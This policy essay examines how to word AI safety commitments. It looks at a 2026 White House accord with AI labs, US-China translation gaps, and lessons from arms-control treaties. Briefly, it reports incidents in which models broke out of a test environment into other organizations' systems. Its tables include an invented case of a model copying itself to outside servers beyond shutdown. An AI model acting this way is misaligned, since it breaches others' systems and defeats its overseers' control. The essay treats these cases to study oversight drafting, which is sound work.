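President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", which *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes in detail. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House published for these layers on December 3.

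| Layer | Promise in September | Date added in December | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31; have minimum standards in place by January 31 | How strict the minimum is |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31 | What the team may see and whom it may overrule |
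| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31 | When the audit ends and who reads it |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by January 31 | What follows if it does not meet |

The December deadlines made it possible to check several promises, but mostly only their first steps. A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the auditor starts work a year later. The verbs also vary in strength. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed to" having minimum standards, but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet. If the committee didn't meet because directors were busy in January, the company could still say it had aimed to hold the meeting.

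In September the companies promised to keep their models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". The promise followed several incidents, including four reported by Anthropic in which, as Mascellino recounts, its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. The December statement changed the wording to "unexpected ways". Suppose a developer knows from testing that its model breaks into other systems about once in a thousand runs and releases it anyway. The next break-in would be unintended but hard to call unexpected, so the December wording might not cover it.

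The auditor's job also changed between September and December. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the September wording, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass. In December the task became "to monitor model safety", which suggests that the auditor will examine the models themselves. An auditing firm drawing up its contract this month has to choose between these two readings or ask which is meant.

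The Accord's provision for internal auditors has a similar problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal auditors as reporting directly to the board and having unrestricted access to information inside the company. Under the Accord, their reports go to a board committee, but the published wording gives them no right of access to company information.

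Who must carry out the duty is also less clear than it looks. Elon Musk signed for xAI, while the December statement lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Google's independent directors sit on the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it is unclear how much it would have to do under a promise about "training and deploying frontier models."

The signatories and the government also disagree about how far the Accord goes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg agreed with Amodei on this point and said the companies would do more over time (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). The text itself mentions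 only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law.

One more sentence would give the audit an end date and a standard that the company does not set for itself:

> By June 30, 2027, each company will publish its external auditor's opinion on whether the company's current controls would have prevented the incidents listed in Annex A.

### Promises about intent

Duties between governments often depend on a state of mind, which no outsider can observe. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies or commercial sectors.

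The United States wanted the last condition because it spies on foreign companies, for example to learn about weapons sales or sanctions evasion. It considers this legitimate as long as its agencies don't pass what they learn to American firms. A plain ban on hacking companies would have prohibited spying by both governments. Other agreements also use purpose to separate permitted conduct from banned conduct. The chemical weapons ban, for example, has an exemption for law enforcement.

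In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported that breaches by groups based in China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces. FireEye could count only the breaches it detected, and the remaining hackers may have become more careful. The understanding probably reinforced a decline that was already under way, but nobody can say by how much.

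The fall was not complete even at first. Another American company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and drug companies within three weeks of the announcement, starting the day after it.

In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign carried out in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and senior American officials said that the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the United States was fabricating facts and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

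To prove a violation, the United States had to show that the Chinese government was behind the theft or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial. The charges show how hard it is to prove a commercial purpose. According to prosecutors, the hackers took data from more than 45 technology companies and the personal details of over 100,000 US Navy personnel. Taking the Navy data was ordinary espionage, which the understanding allows. A stolen design for a satellite component could be meant for a rival manufacturer, the armed forces, or both, and the evidence of who received it is inside China.

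The word "knowingly" is a separate obstacle, because officials can deny knowing what a ministry's hackers do on their own time. In 2017 the Justice Department charged three men at a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with stealing business data from companies including Siemens. Private researchers had linked the firm to the Ministry of State Security, but the charges did not allege that the government was involved.

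A similar promise about AI would be even harder to judge, because a stolen model is useful to an army and a software company alike. Drafters can get around some of this by replacing the intent with an act that would reveal it, and by giving each government a way to put the other on notice:

> Neither government will give any company a copy of model weights that its agencies obtained without the owner's consent. If one government sends the other evidence that a person on the other's territory has stolen model weights, the other will investigate and report what it has done within 30 days.

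The first sentence still concerns something secret, but a document or a defector could prove a handover, while a purpose is always open to argument. It also leaves governments free to steal weights for their own use, which they would probably insist on. The second sentence addresses the problem with "knowingly", since a government that has received the evidence can't easily claim ignorance. The 2015 understanding contained a weaker version, which promised "timely responses" to requests for help but set no number of days. If a reply is missing on day 31, both sides can see that, even if they never agree on who stole the weights or why.

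## Writing the commitment in two languages

Two governments can agree on the wording of a commitment in one language and still disagree about its meaning once they translate it. American and Chinese officials each work mainly from the version in their own language, so the drafters have to decide which versions are authoritative and check that both impose the same duties.

### Which version counts

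An authentic text is a language version that the parties accept as the agreement itself. Any other version is only a translation. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two authentic texts have equal authority unless the parties agree that one of them prevails. A reader presumes that each term has the same meaning in both. If the ordinary rules of interpretation do not resolve a difference between the texts, the reader must reconcile them in light of the treaty's object and purpose, as the Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* explains.

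In the Mavrommatis case of 1924, an international court had to interpret Britain's mandate over Palestine, whose English and French texts were equally authoritative. The English text used "public control" and the French used *contrôle public*, which can mean mere supervision. The court chose the narrower meaning because it fitted both texts. The drafters of the Vienna Convention chose not to make this a general rule, so a reader today can't assume that the narrower meaning applies.

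In practice, courts often favor the clearer text or the one in the language they know best, according to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*. In *Determining Indeterminacy*, Martino argues that Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers only a "veneer of certainty" because it presumes that the texts agree when often they do not.

The parties can avoid the problem by adding a third text that prevails when the other two differ. China and Germany did this in their 2003 investment treaty, which has Chinese, German and English versions and gives priority to the English. That works less well between China and the United States, because English is already the language of one side. A French text would be neutral, but it would bind both governments to words that their negotiators never discussed. The parties will therefore probably choose two equal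 texts, and the drafters will have to find the differences before anyone signs. In a non-binding commitment, where Article 33 does not formally apply, they should also state that both versions count equally.

### Chinese terms with more than one English rendering

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Nuclear experts have a way to separate the two. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015), which the five recognized nuclear powers wrote together, uses *anquan* for safety and *anbao* for security. AI officials have no such convention. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an official document from 2025, has *anquan* in its title and uses the word for "safety guardrails" that include protection against data leaks and attacks on a model, which many English speakers would call security.

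*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes the framework in Chinese and English. The quotations show how much the English translation of a single Chinese word can vary.

| Chinese term | English renderings | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan* | "safe", "safety", "security" | A duty may or may not cover theft and hacking. |
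| *kekong* | "controllable", "manageable" | A person can manage a system without being able to stop it. |
| *guankong* | "control", "management" | The framework's passage on weapons knowledge has both in English. |
| *shikong fengxian* | "loss-of-control risks", "uncontrolled risks" | An uncontrolled risk could be any danger that nobody is managing. |
| *fengxian* | "risk" | The word is fairly stable, but the English sometimes adds "risks" where the Chinese has no such word. |

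"Manageable" comes from the English version of a 2022 Chinese government paper on autonomous weapons. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) quotes that version, which calls for weapons that are "secure, reliable, manageable", but elsewhere describes China's position as requiring weapons that people can use "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably".

The widest gap concerns *shikong*, the usual Chinese term for "loss of control". Consider this invented clause:

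> Each side will notify the other within 24 hours of any loss of control (*shikong*) of an AI system.

In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts define loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's definition also covers a system that fails to operate as humans intended, even if they can still stop it. The Chinese framework extends *shikong* (loss of control) to cases where terrorists obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through a model.

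| Invented case | Report under the American definition? | Report under the Chinese usage? |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside servers, and engineers can't shut it down. | Yes | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a company's files by mistake, and an engineer stops it within a minute. | No | Yes, if read literally |
| A terrorist group learns from a model how to make a nerve agent. The model itself works normally. | No | Yes |

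If each government followed its own version, China would report the nerve agent case and the United States would not. Chinese officials who later learned of a similar American case could reasonably suspect that Washington had hidden it.

The English term "loss of control" is not settled either. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) set out to write a definition because they found none that policymakers could act on. Mueller and Snell (2026) found that even people who write about loss of control at length often don't first establish what control is. The drafters would do better to describe the event: "The people responsible for an AI system have tried to stop it and failed." This description doesn't cover weapons knowledge, so if the parties also want to hear about that, they can write a separate duty for it.

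### "Acknowledge" and *chengren*

The United States and China have had a translation gap of this kind since the 1970s. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text rendered "acknowledges" as *renshi dao*, roughly "is aware". According to the Taipei Times (2018), the State Department objected to an earlier American draft that attributed the one-China view to "all people" on either side. Many people in Taiwan considered themselves Taiwanese and did not hold that view.

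The communiqué that established diplomatic relations in January 1979 again used "acknowledges" in English, this time for "the Chinese position" on Taiwan, but the Chinese text changed the verb to *chengren*. In everyday speech *chengren* can mean "admit" or "acknowledge", but it is also the standard diplomatic word for recognizing a government. The Chinese text uses the same verb where the English says the United States "recognizes" Beijing as the sole legal government of China.

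Each government based its policy on its own version. *One China Framework at 50* points out that Washington acknowledged Beijing's position but did not recognize it. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Senate in 1979 that the United States regarded the English text as binding. Two months later, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for arms sales to the island. Beijing holds that the United States accepted in 1979 that Taiwan is part of China, and it calls the arms sales and official visits violations of the communiqués.

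The gap may well have helped the two governments establish relations. They could leave it unresolved because "acknowledges" describes an attitude and doesn't require anyone to act.

### The same phrase with different tests

Two sides can disagree about what a phrase means even when it is translated accurately. Chinese and American leaders have both endorsed "human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's framework says that AI should always be "under human control". For other weapons, however, the two countries have quite different standards for what a human must do.

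"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In the Brookings glossary, it requires a well-tested weapon and well-trained operators who make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. Tsinghua CISS notes that the phrase is not an official military term in China. Its experts understand the phrase to mean that a human confirms critical steps, including the moment before a strike.

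Official policies use other wording. A US Defense Department directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them narrowly. A weapon qualifies only if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, operates without any human control during the whole mission, has no means of termination, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways humans cannot predict.

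Suppose an operator sends a drone to search an area for enemy radars. The drone attacks one without asking for confirmation, but the operator could have called it back at any time.

| Test | Does the drone pass? |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as American experts define it | Yes, if the operator knew enough about the area and the weapon |
| Meaningful human control, as Chinese experts understand it | No, because nobody confirmed the strike |
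| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably, since "appropriate" leaves room for the commander |
| China's definition of unacceptable weapons | Yes, because the operator could stop it |

The Chinese experts' reading is stricter than their government's proposed ban, so a negotiator can't be sure which test a phrase implies, even knowing which country it comes from. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, wants to extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, but says in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that the principle's definition and scope need further discussion. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026, which calls for a human to be "involved", leaves the same questions open.

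United Nations negotiators have not settled whether the standard for autonomous weapons should be human "judgement" or human "control". *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) describes a draft that could form the basis of a future instrument on these weapons. The draft's 2025 versions called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the rival terms without choosing one as the test. During the Geneva conference in November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The conference gave an expert group until 2028 to keep working on the text and recommend whether it should be binding. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

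### What readers make of "likely"

Commitments about risk often depend on words such as "likely". Psychologists have measured how people understand these words in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC gives each word a numerical range, so that "very likely", for example, means a probability above 90 percent.

Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation*, asked Chinese and British readers what number each IPCC term implied. The first study involved 84 psychology students in Shandong and 110 in London, and the second 105 people in a park in Jinan and 80 in Hyde Park. The Chinese readers saw the IPCC's official Chinese terms, except for one that the researchers corrected.

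| IPCC term | IPCC meaning | Chinese students' median | Median in the Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 50% | 50% |

Chinese readers' median estimate for "likely" was the same as for "about as likely as not". British readers' answers also tended toward 50 percent, but less strongly. Among the students, the British answers averaged 32 percentage points from 50 percent, and the Chinese answers averaged 20. Only 37 percent of the British students and 6 percent of the Chinese students put all seven terms in the intended order.

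The researchers corrected one term, "unlikely". The official Chinese report had translated it as *bu keneng*, which means "impossible", and 51 percent of the Chinese students read the Chinese phrase as a probability of zero. The study can't separate the effects of translation from those of culture. It also presented the terms alone, without climate sentences or the IPCC's table of meanings, so the gap might be smaller in a real document.

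*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey experiment with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group could consult the table of meanings, while the other saw the numbers printed beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most put "very likely" at around 70 percent. The average reading of "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as less than 10 percent, was 41 percent, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

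Printing the intended numerical range in the same sentence as the term roughly doubled the share of answers within that range for the extreme terms, from 19 to 37 percent for "very likely" and from 16 to 32 percent for "very unlikely". It also brought readings in different languages closer together, but most answers still fell outside the range.

The participants were members of the public. Diplomats and lawyers would probably read a definition more carefully, but a drafter still has little reason to keep the word at all. A commitment such as "Each side will warn the other if it estimates the chance of harm abroad at more than 20 percent" has the same threshold in both languages. The two governments may estimate the chance differently, but they would then be disagreeing about the facts rather than the wording.

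### Drafting and checking both versions

The safest method is to draft in both languages at once. Each delegation brings someone who can write in the other's language, and the group finishes a sentence in both versions before it starts the next. If an English word has no stable Chinese equivalent, the group can change the English. Instead of "safety incident", for example, it could write "an accident with an AI system or the theft of its weights", so nobody has to guess what *anquan* covers. Such changes are much harder once the English is finished, because each one reopens terms the two sides have already agreed on.

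The next step is back-translation. A translator who hasn't seen the English text turns the Chinese into English, and the drafters compare the result with the original. This would have caught "impossible" in the climate report. It would also catch an error in Tsinghua CISS's English, in which terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge from AI "without insufficient management." The Chinese means the opposite, that they could obtain it if nobody manages that knowledge effectively.

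Back-translation misses words that have a wider meaning in one language than in the other. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", but a translator will often turn it back into "safety", and the drafters will see a perfect match. Each delegation should therefore also apply its own version to the same few cases, as in the table on loss of control, and compare its answers with the other's.

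### What joint glossaries have achieved

A joint glossary lets experts settle terms before a negotiation begins. Three projects have tried this between rival powers.

| Project | Terms | Method | What stayed unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear powers | 227 in 2015; 60 in the 2022 edition | Government experts agreed on definitions by consensus in four languages. | Much of the vocabulary of disarmament |
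| US-Russian cyber project | 20 in 2011; 20 more by 2014 | Unofficial experts agreed on joint definitions in closed meetings. | Whether the subject includes harmful content |
| US-Chinese AI project | 26 in 2024; ten more by January 2026 on the American side | Each side's unofficial experts wrote their own definitions. | Most differences, which the two lists leave side by side |

The nuclear glossary grew out of an unofficial US-Chinese one with about 1,000 terms, according to the National Academies, the American scientific body that helped produce the earlier glossary. Critics complained that the five governments had borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries and avoided difficult terms. The European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) reports an official's reply that adopting those definitions reaffirmed earlier work.

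The four versions differ despite the consensus. The 2015 English entry on "nuclear stockpile stewardship" describes a program that any country could have, while the French heading calls it an American program. In the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms (2022 Edition)* (2022), the English foreword mentions "60 new terms", but the Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total number of entries.

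The cyber experts began with terms containing "cyber", such as "cyberspace" and "cyber attack", according to the EastWest Institute, the research organization that ran the project with Moscow State University. *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated version)* (Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues, 2014) added the second set of terms. But the Russian government prefers to negotiate about "information security", which also covers content it considers dangerous, and no list of agreed cyber terms could settle that political dispute.

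According to Brookings (2025), the AI project began because participants in a US-Chinese expert dialogue found that a lack of definitions kept them from understanding each other's views precisely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 but exchanged definitions for only nine. Exchanging definitions exposes disagreements that a consensus glossary would probably leave out, such as the one over loss of control. However, it gives negotiators two definitions to choose from instead of one they can adopt.

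No published agreement appears to have adopted definitions from any of the three glossaries. The nuclear powers submitted theirs to conferences on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its foreword says it has no legal status and commits nobody in future negotiations. The American AI glossary defines "strategic stability" as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force. The two governments still gave the phrase different meanings at their May 2026 summit.

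A glossary affects a commitment only if the commitment refers to it. Negotiators could start with the parallel AI definitions, agree on one version of the few terms that create duties, and add a clause such as this:

> Annex B defines "AI incident", "loss of control" and "human control" in Chinese and English. Those definitions apply throughout this text, and both language versions count equally.

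## Using annexes, agreed statements and a body that revises them

An annex can hold more than bilingual definitions. AI methods change faster than governments can renegotiate an agreement, so drafters can keep the main text short and put the details in attached texts that are easier to change. The examples in this table are invented.

| Part | What belongs in it | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
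| Main text | Duties that should last | "Each side will report serious accidents with covered models." | The governments, by a new agreement |
| Annex | Lists, figures, definitions and forms | The compute threshold and the reporting form | A commission, within limits set by the main text |
| Agreed statement | The answer to a doubt the negotiators already have | "A trial version that customers can use counts as released." | Both sides together |
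| Commission | Questions that nobody foresaw | Whether a new kind of model is covered | The governments, by a new agreement |

The main text should make the attachments part of the agreement and state which text prevails if they conflict. Otherwise, a government that dislikes an annex can dismiss it as background.

### A definition that only one side accepted

An agreed statement counts because both sides accepted it, whereas a unilateral statement records only one side's view, even if it appears in the same set of documents.

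In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. NTI's *SALT I* reproduces the Interim Agreement, which has only eight articles, along with its attachments. The attachments include agreed statements, which the heads of both delegations initialed, and "common understandings", in which one negotiator made a statement and the other replied that his side saw the matter the same way. They also include unilateral statements, which received no such reply.

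Article II of the Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but did not define either word. The Americans wanted a limit on volume, because a larger missile can carry more or bigger warheads, but the Soviet delegation refused. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would treat any missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, and that it expected the Soviet side to take this into account.

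The largest light missile was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic meters. In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing a replacement, the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic meters, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). The SS-19 was about 45 percent larger than the SS-11 and clearly a heavy missile under the American definition.

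The United States complained in early 1975 but conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled the complaint, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the Soviet negotiators had rejected the definition because they knew how big the missile would be. The American statement may have caused more misunderstanding in Washington than in Moscow. It led some in Congress to think the agreement limited missile size, and they asked Graybeal whether the SS-19 violated the agreement "as presented to Congress".

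A unilateral statement still gives the other side notice, and a government that receives one should answer it so that its silence isn't later taken for consent. In 1972 the Soviet delegation claimed a right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did. The Americans rejected the claim in writing, and rejected it again when the Soviets repeated it on the day of signature. If the other side refuses to accept a limit, a drafter should assume that the agreement doesn't contain it and decide whether the agreement is still worth signing.

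### Silos that could grow by "10–15 percent"

The negotiators also tried to limit missiles indirectly, by restricting the size of their underground silos. During the summit, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said irritably, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes" (Aftergood, 2010, *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control*).

The two sides argued about one adverb in the limit on silo size until the day before the signing. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, President Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger arrived with Washington's approval for a sentence barring any increase. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko then offered what he called a concession, that silo size would not be "substantially" increased. Kissinger proposed "significantly" instead, with a separate statement defining it as 10–15 percent. Leonid Smirnov, a Soviet deputy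 premier, thought this too specific and asked what would happen if a silo grew by 15½ percent.

Kissinger's version prevailed. In an agreed statement, the parties promised not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", and a common understanding limited any increase to "10-15 percent of the present dimensions". They did not specify which dimensions the limit applied to.

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is:

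*V* = (π/4) × diameter² × depth

If only the depth grows by 15 percent, the volume also grows by 15 percent. If only the diameter grows by 15 percent, the volume grows by 32 percent, because 1.15² ≈ 1.32. If both do, the volume grows by 52 percent, because 1.15³ ≈ 1.52.

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that the talks had made clear that a silo could grow by 15 percent in one dimension, or by some combination of the two, but not by 15 percent in both. The text did not include this explanation. American intelligence found no silos that had grown beyond the limit, but the SS-19 fitted anyway, since a limit on silo size constrains missile size only if the missiles already fill their silos.

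SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited volume directly. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, let a silo's internal volume grow by up to 32 percent, through its diameter, its depth or both. A silo that became 10 percent wider could therefore become only about 9 percent deeper, since 1.32 / 1.10² ≈ 1.09. An agreed statement gave the date from which to measure "original" volume. The volume limit ruled out the 52 percent reading, although it allowed a silo to become 32 percent deeper if its width stayed the same.

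The treaty also defined a heavy missile as one that exceeded the heaviest existing light missile in launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them). It named the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile. This closed the gap that had allowed the SS-19, but the SS-19 itself still counted as light.

Even then, the treaty gave no weight in kilograms. The American government said it would limit its own new missile to a launch-weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600, and the Soviet side did not respond. Senator John Glenn complained at the 1979 hearing that this repeated the mistake of 1972. A CIA official replied that the figures were only limits the United States was setting for itself. The Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would observe it.

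### Writing rules for technology that does not exist

The negotiators of the ABM Treaty knew that missile defenses might someday use lasers instead of interceptor missiles, and they wrote an agreed statement about it. The Reagan administration later used that statement to justify its reinterpretation of the treaty.

The dispute was over three provisions. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V, each party promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Agreed Statement D dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles". According to NTI's summary, if anyone created such systems, the parties would discuss specific limits in their joint commission and would then have to agree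 on them.

| Provision | Broad reading, announced in 1985 | Narrow reading, used until then |
|---|---|---|
| Article II | The treaty covers only interceptors, launchers and radars of the kinds known in 1972. | The treaty covers anything that does the job. The three components are examples. |
| Article V | The ban applies to space-based versions of those components. | The ban applies to all space-based systems, including lasers. |
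| Agreed Statement D | This is the only rule on new technology. It allows development and testing, and requires talks before deployment. | This is an extra limit on new technology at fixed sites on land, where Article V allows development and testing. |

The best argument for the broad reading is that negotiators don't usually write unnecessary statements. If Article II already included lasers, the treaty's ordinary limits would have applied to them without Statement D. The statement also refers to systems that the parties might create in the future, and they couldn't create those systems without developing them.

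Supporters of the narrow reading could answer that Statement D did have a purpose. Article III allowed each side a few fixed sites on land, with specified numbers of interceptors and radars. Without the statement, a government might have argued that it could add lasers at those sites, because the article set no number for them. The statement's opening words refer to this limit on deployment, not to the ban in Article V. The word "currently" would also be odd in a definition meant to cover only the technology of 1972. The narrow reading seems clearly stronger, but the broad one had some basis.

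National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane announced the broad reading on television in October 1985. After protests from Congress and allied governments, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep its missile defense program within the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the classified negotiating record and reported in March 1987 that it did not support the broad reading. He also found that the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty.

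Congress then refused to pay for tests that only the broad reading would allow. When the Senate approved a different missile treaty in 1988, it added the condition that presidents must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

By then the treaty's vague wording was also a problem. It prohibited giving other kinds of missiles the ability to stop strategic ones, or testing them "in an ABM mode", but gave no figures. Graybeal had defended this in 1979, arguing that the other side would try to design around an exact limit. The vague wording had helped the United States in 1975, when it complained that a Soviet air-defense radar seemed to be tracking strategic missiles. The Soviet Union denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped.

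In the 1990s the United States was building defenses against shorter-range missiles and needed to know which ones the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed. In September 1997 it signed two agreed statements on this with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The first allowed interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second, provided nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometers. The second set the same limits on targets for tests of faster interceptors, but left each government to judge for itself whether those interceptors complied. President Clinton never sent the statements to the Senate, so they did not take effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

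Agreed Statement D failed to make clear whether the existing ban applied to new technology and what the parties could do while they discussed it. An AI agreement could cover both points:

> This agreement applies to every AI system that can do what Article 1 describes, whatever technology it uses. The systems in Annex A are examples. If a party believes that a new technology needs different rules, the commission will discuss it. The existing rules apply until the parties agree on new ones. An agreed statement narrows a duty in this agreement only if it does so expressly.

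The last sentence is there because of Statement D. Its drafters probably intended it as an additional restriction, but once it set a special rule for new technology, others could argue that the general rule did not cover such technology.

### A general ban with a list attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 handles new inventions better because it defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. An Annex on Chemicals lists substances that governments must declare and open to inspection, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

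The Novichok nerve agents show how the Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban and its annex work together. The agents were not in the annex when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the ban already made that use illegal. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add them to the annex, which did not require amending the ban, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The main text also has a gap that no list could close. Its permitted purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which clearly covers tear gas, but governments disagreed about whether it covers drugs that act on the brain and can make people unconscious. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of such drugs into a Moscow theater where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. The operation killed 129 hostages, according to a US State Department statement quoted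 by LatestLY.

The members of the OPCW, the organization that implements the convention, took up the question in December 2021. Their decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), states that aerosol use of these chemicals is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The organization's scientific advisers had found that the safety margin can be very low, because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the drug has to work fast. The decision doesn't address other permitted uses of the same drugs. Because it rests on current knowledge, the members also asked the advisers to keep reviewing the subject.

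The vote was 85 to 10, with Russia among those opposed. According to FDD (2021), an American research institute, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast when members can't reach consensus, and abstentions don't count. This decision therefore needed 64 of the 95 votes. The organization has 193 members, so about half voted neither for nor against.

TASS reported that Russia's envoy objected that the decision contradicted the convention and did not name the chemicals. The envoy said there are about 10,000 such substances, many with uses in farming and medicine. The complaint about names is weak because the convention has always relied on purpose instead of a complete list, and the decision covers only aerosols used in law enforcement.

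The other objection is stronger, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement on a treaty's meaning needs the consent of all the parties. In a 2014 whaling case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat resolutions as such an agreement when some parties, including Japan, had not supported them. In the 2021 vote, 85 governments supported one reading of the exemption, but that probably does not oblige Russia to accept it. Drafters who want majority decisions on meaning to bind everyone need to put that in the original agreement.

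### How the US-Soviet commission worked

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with questions about the SALT I agreements. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who brought whatever advisers they needed to Geneva. The commissioners took turns presiding, and neither could outvote the other. They met at least twice a year, and either could ask for an extra session.

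The main texts gave the commission specific tasks. For example, the Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers as it added new ones on submarines, but the Interim Agreement did not define dismantling. The commission worked out detailed procedures, which took effect in July 1974. They were meant to ensure that restoring a dismantled launcher would take longer than building a new one. The US government did not ask the Senate to approve the procedures, because they added no new limits.

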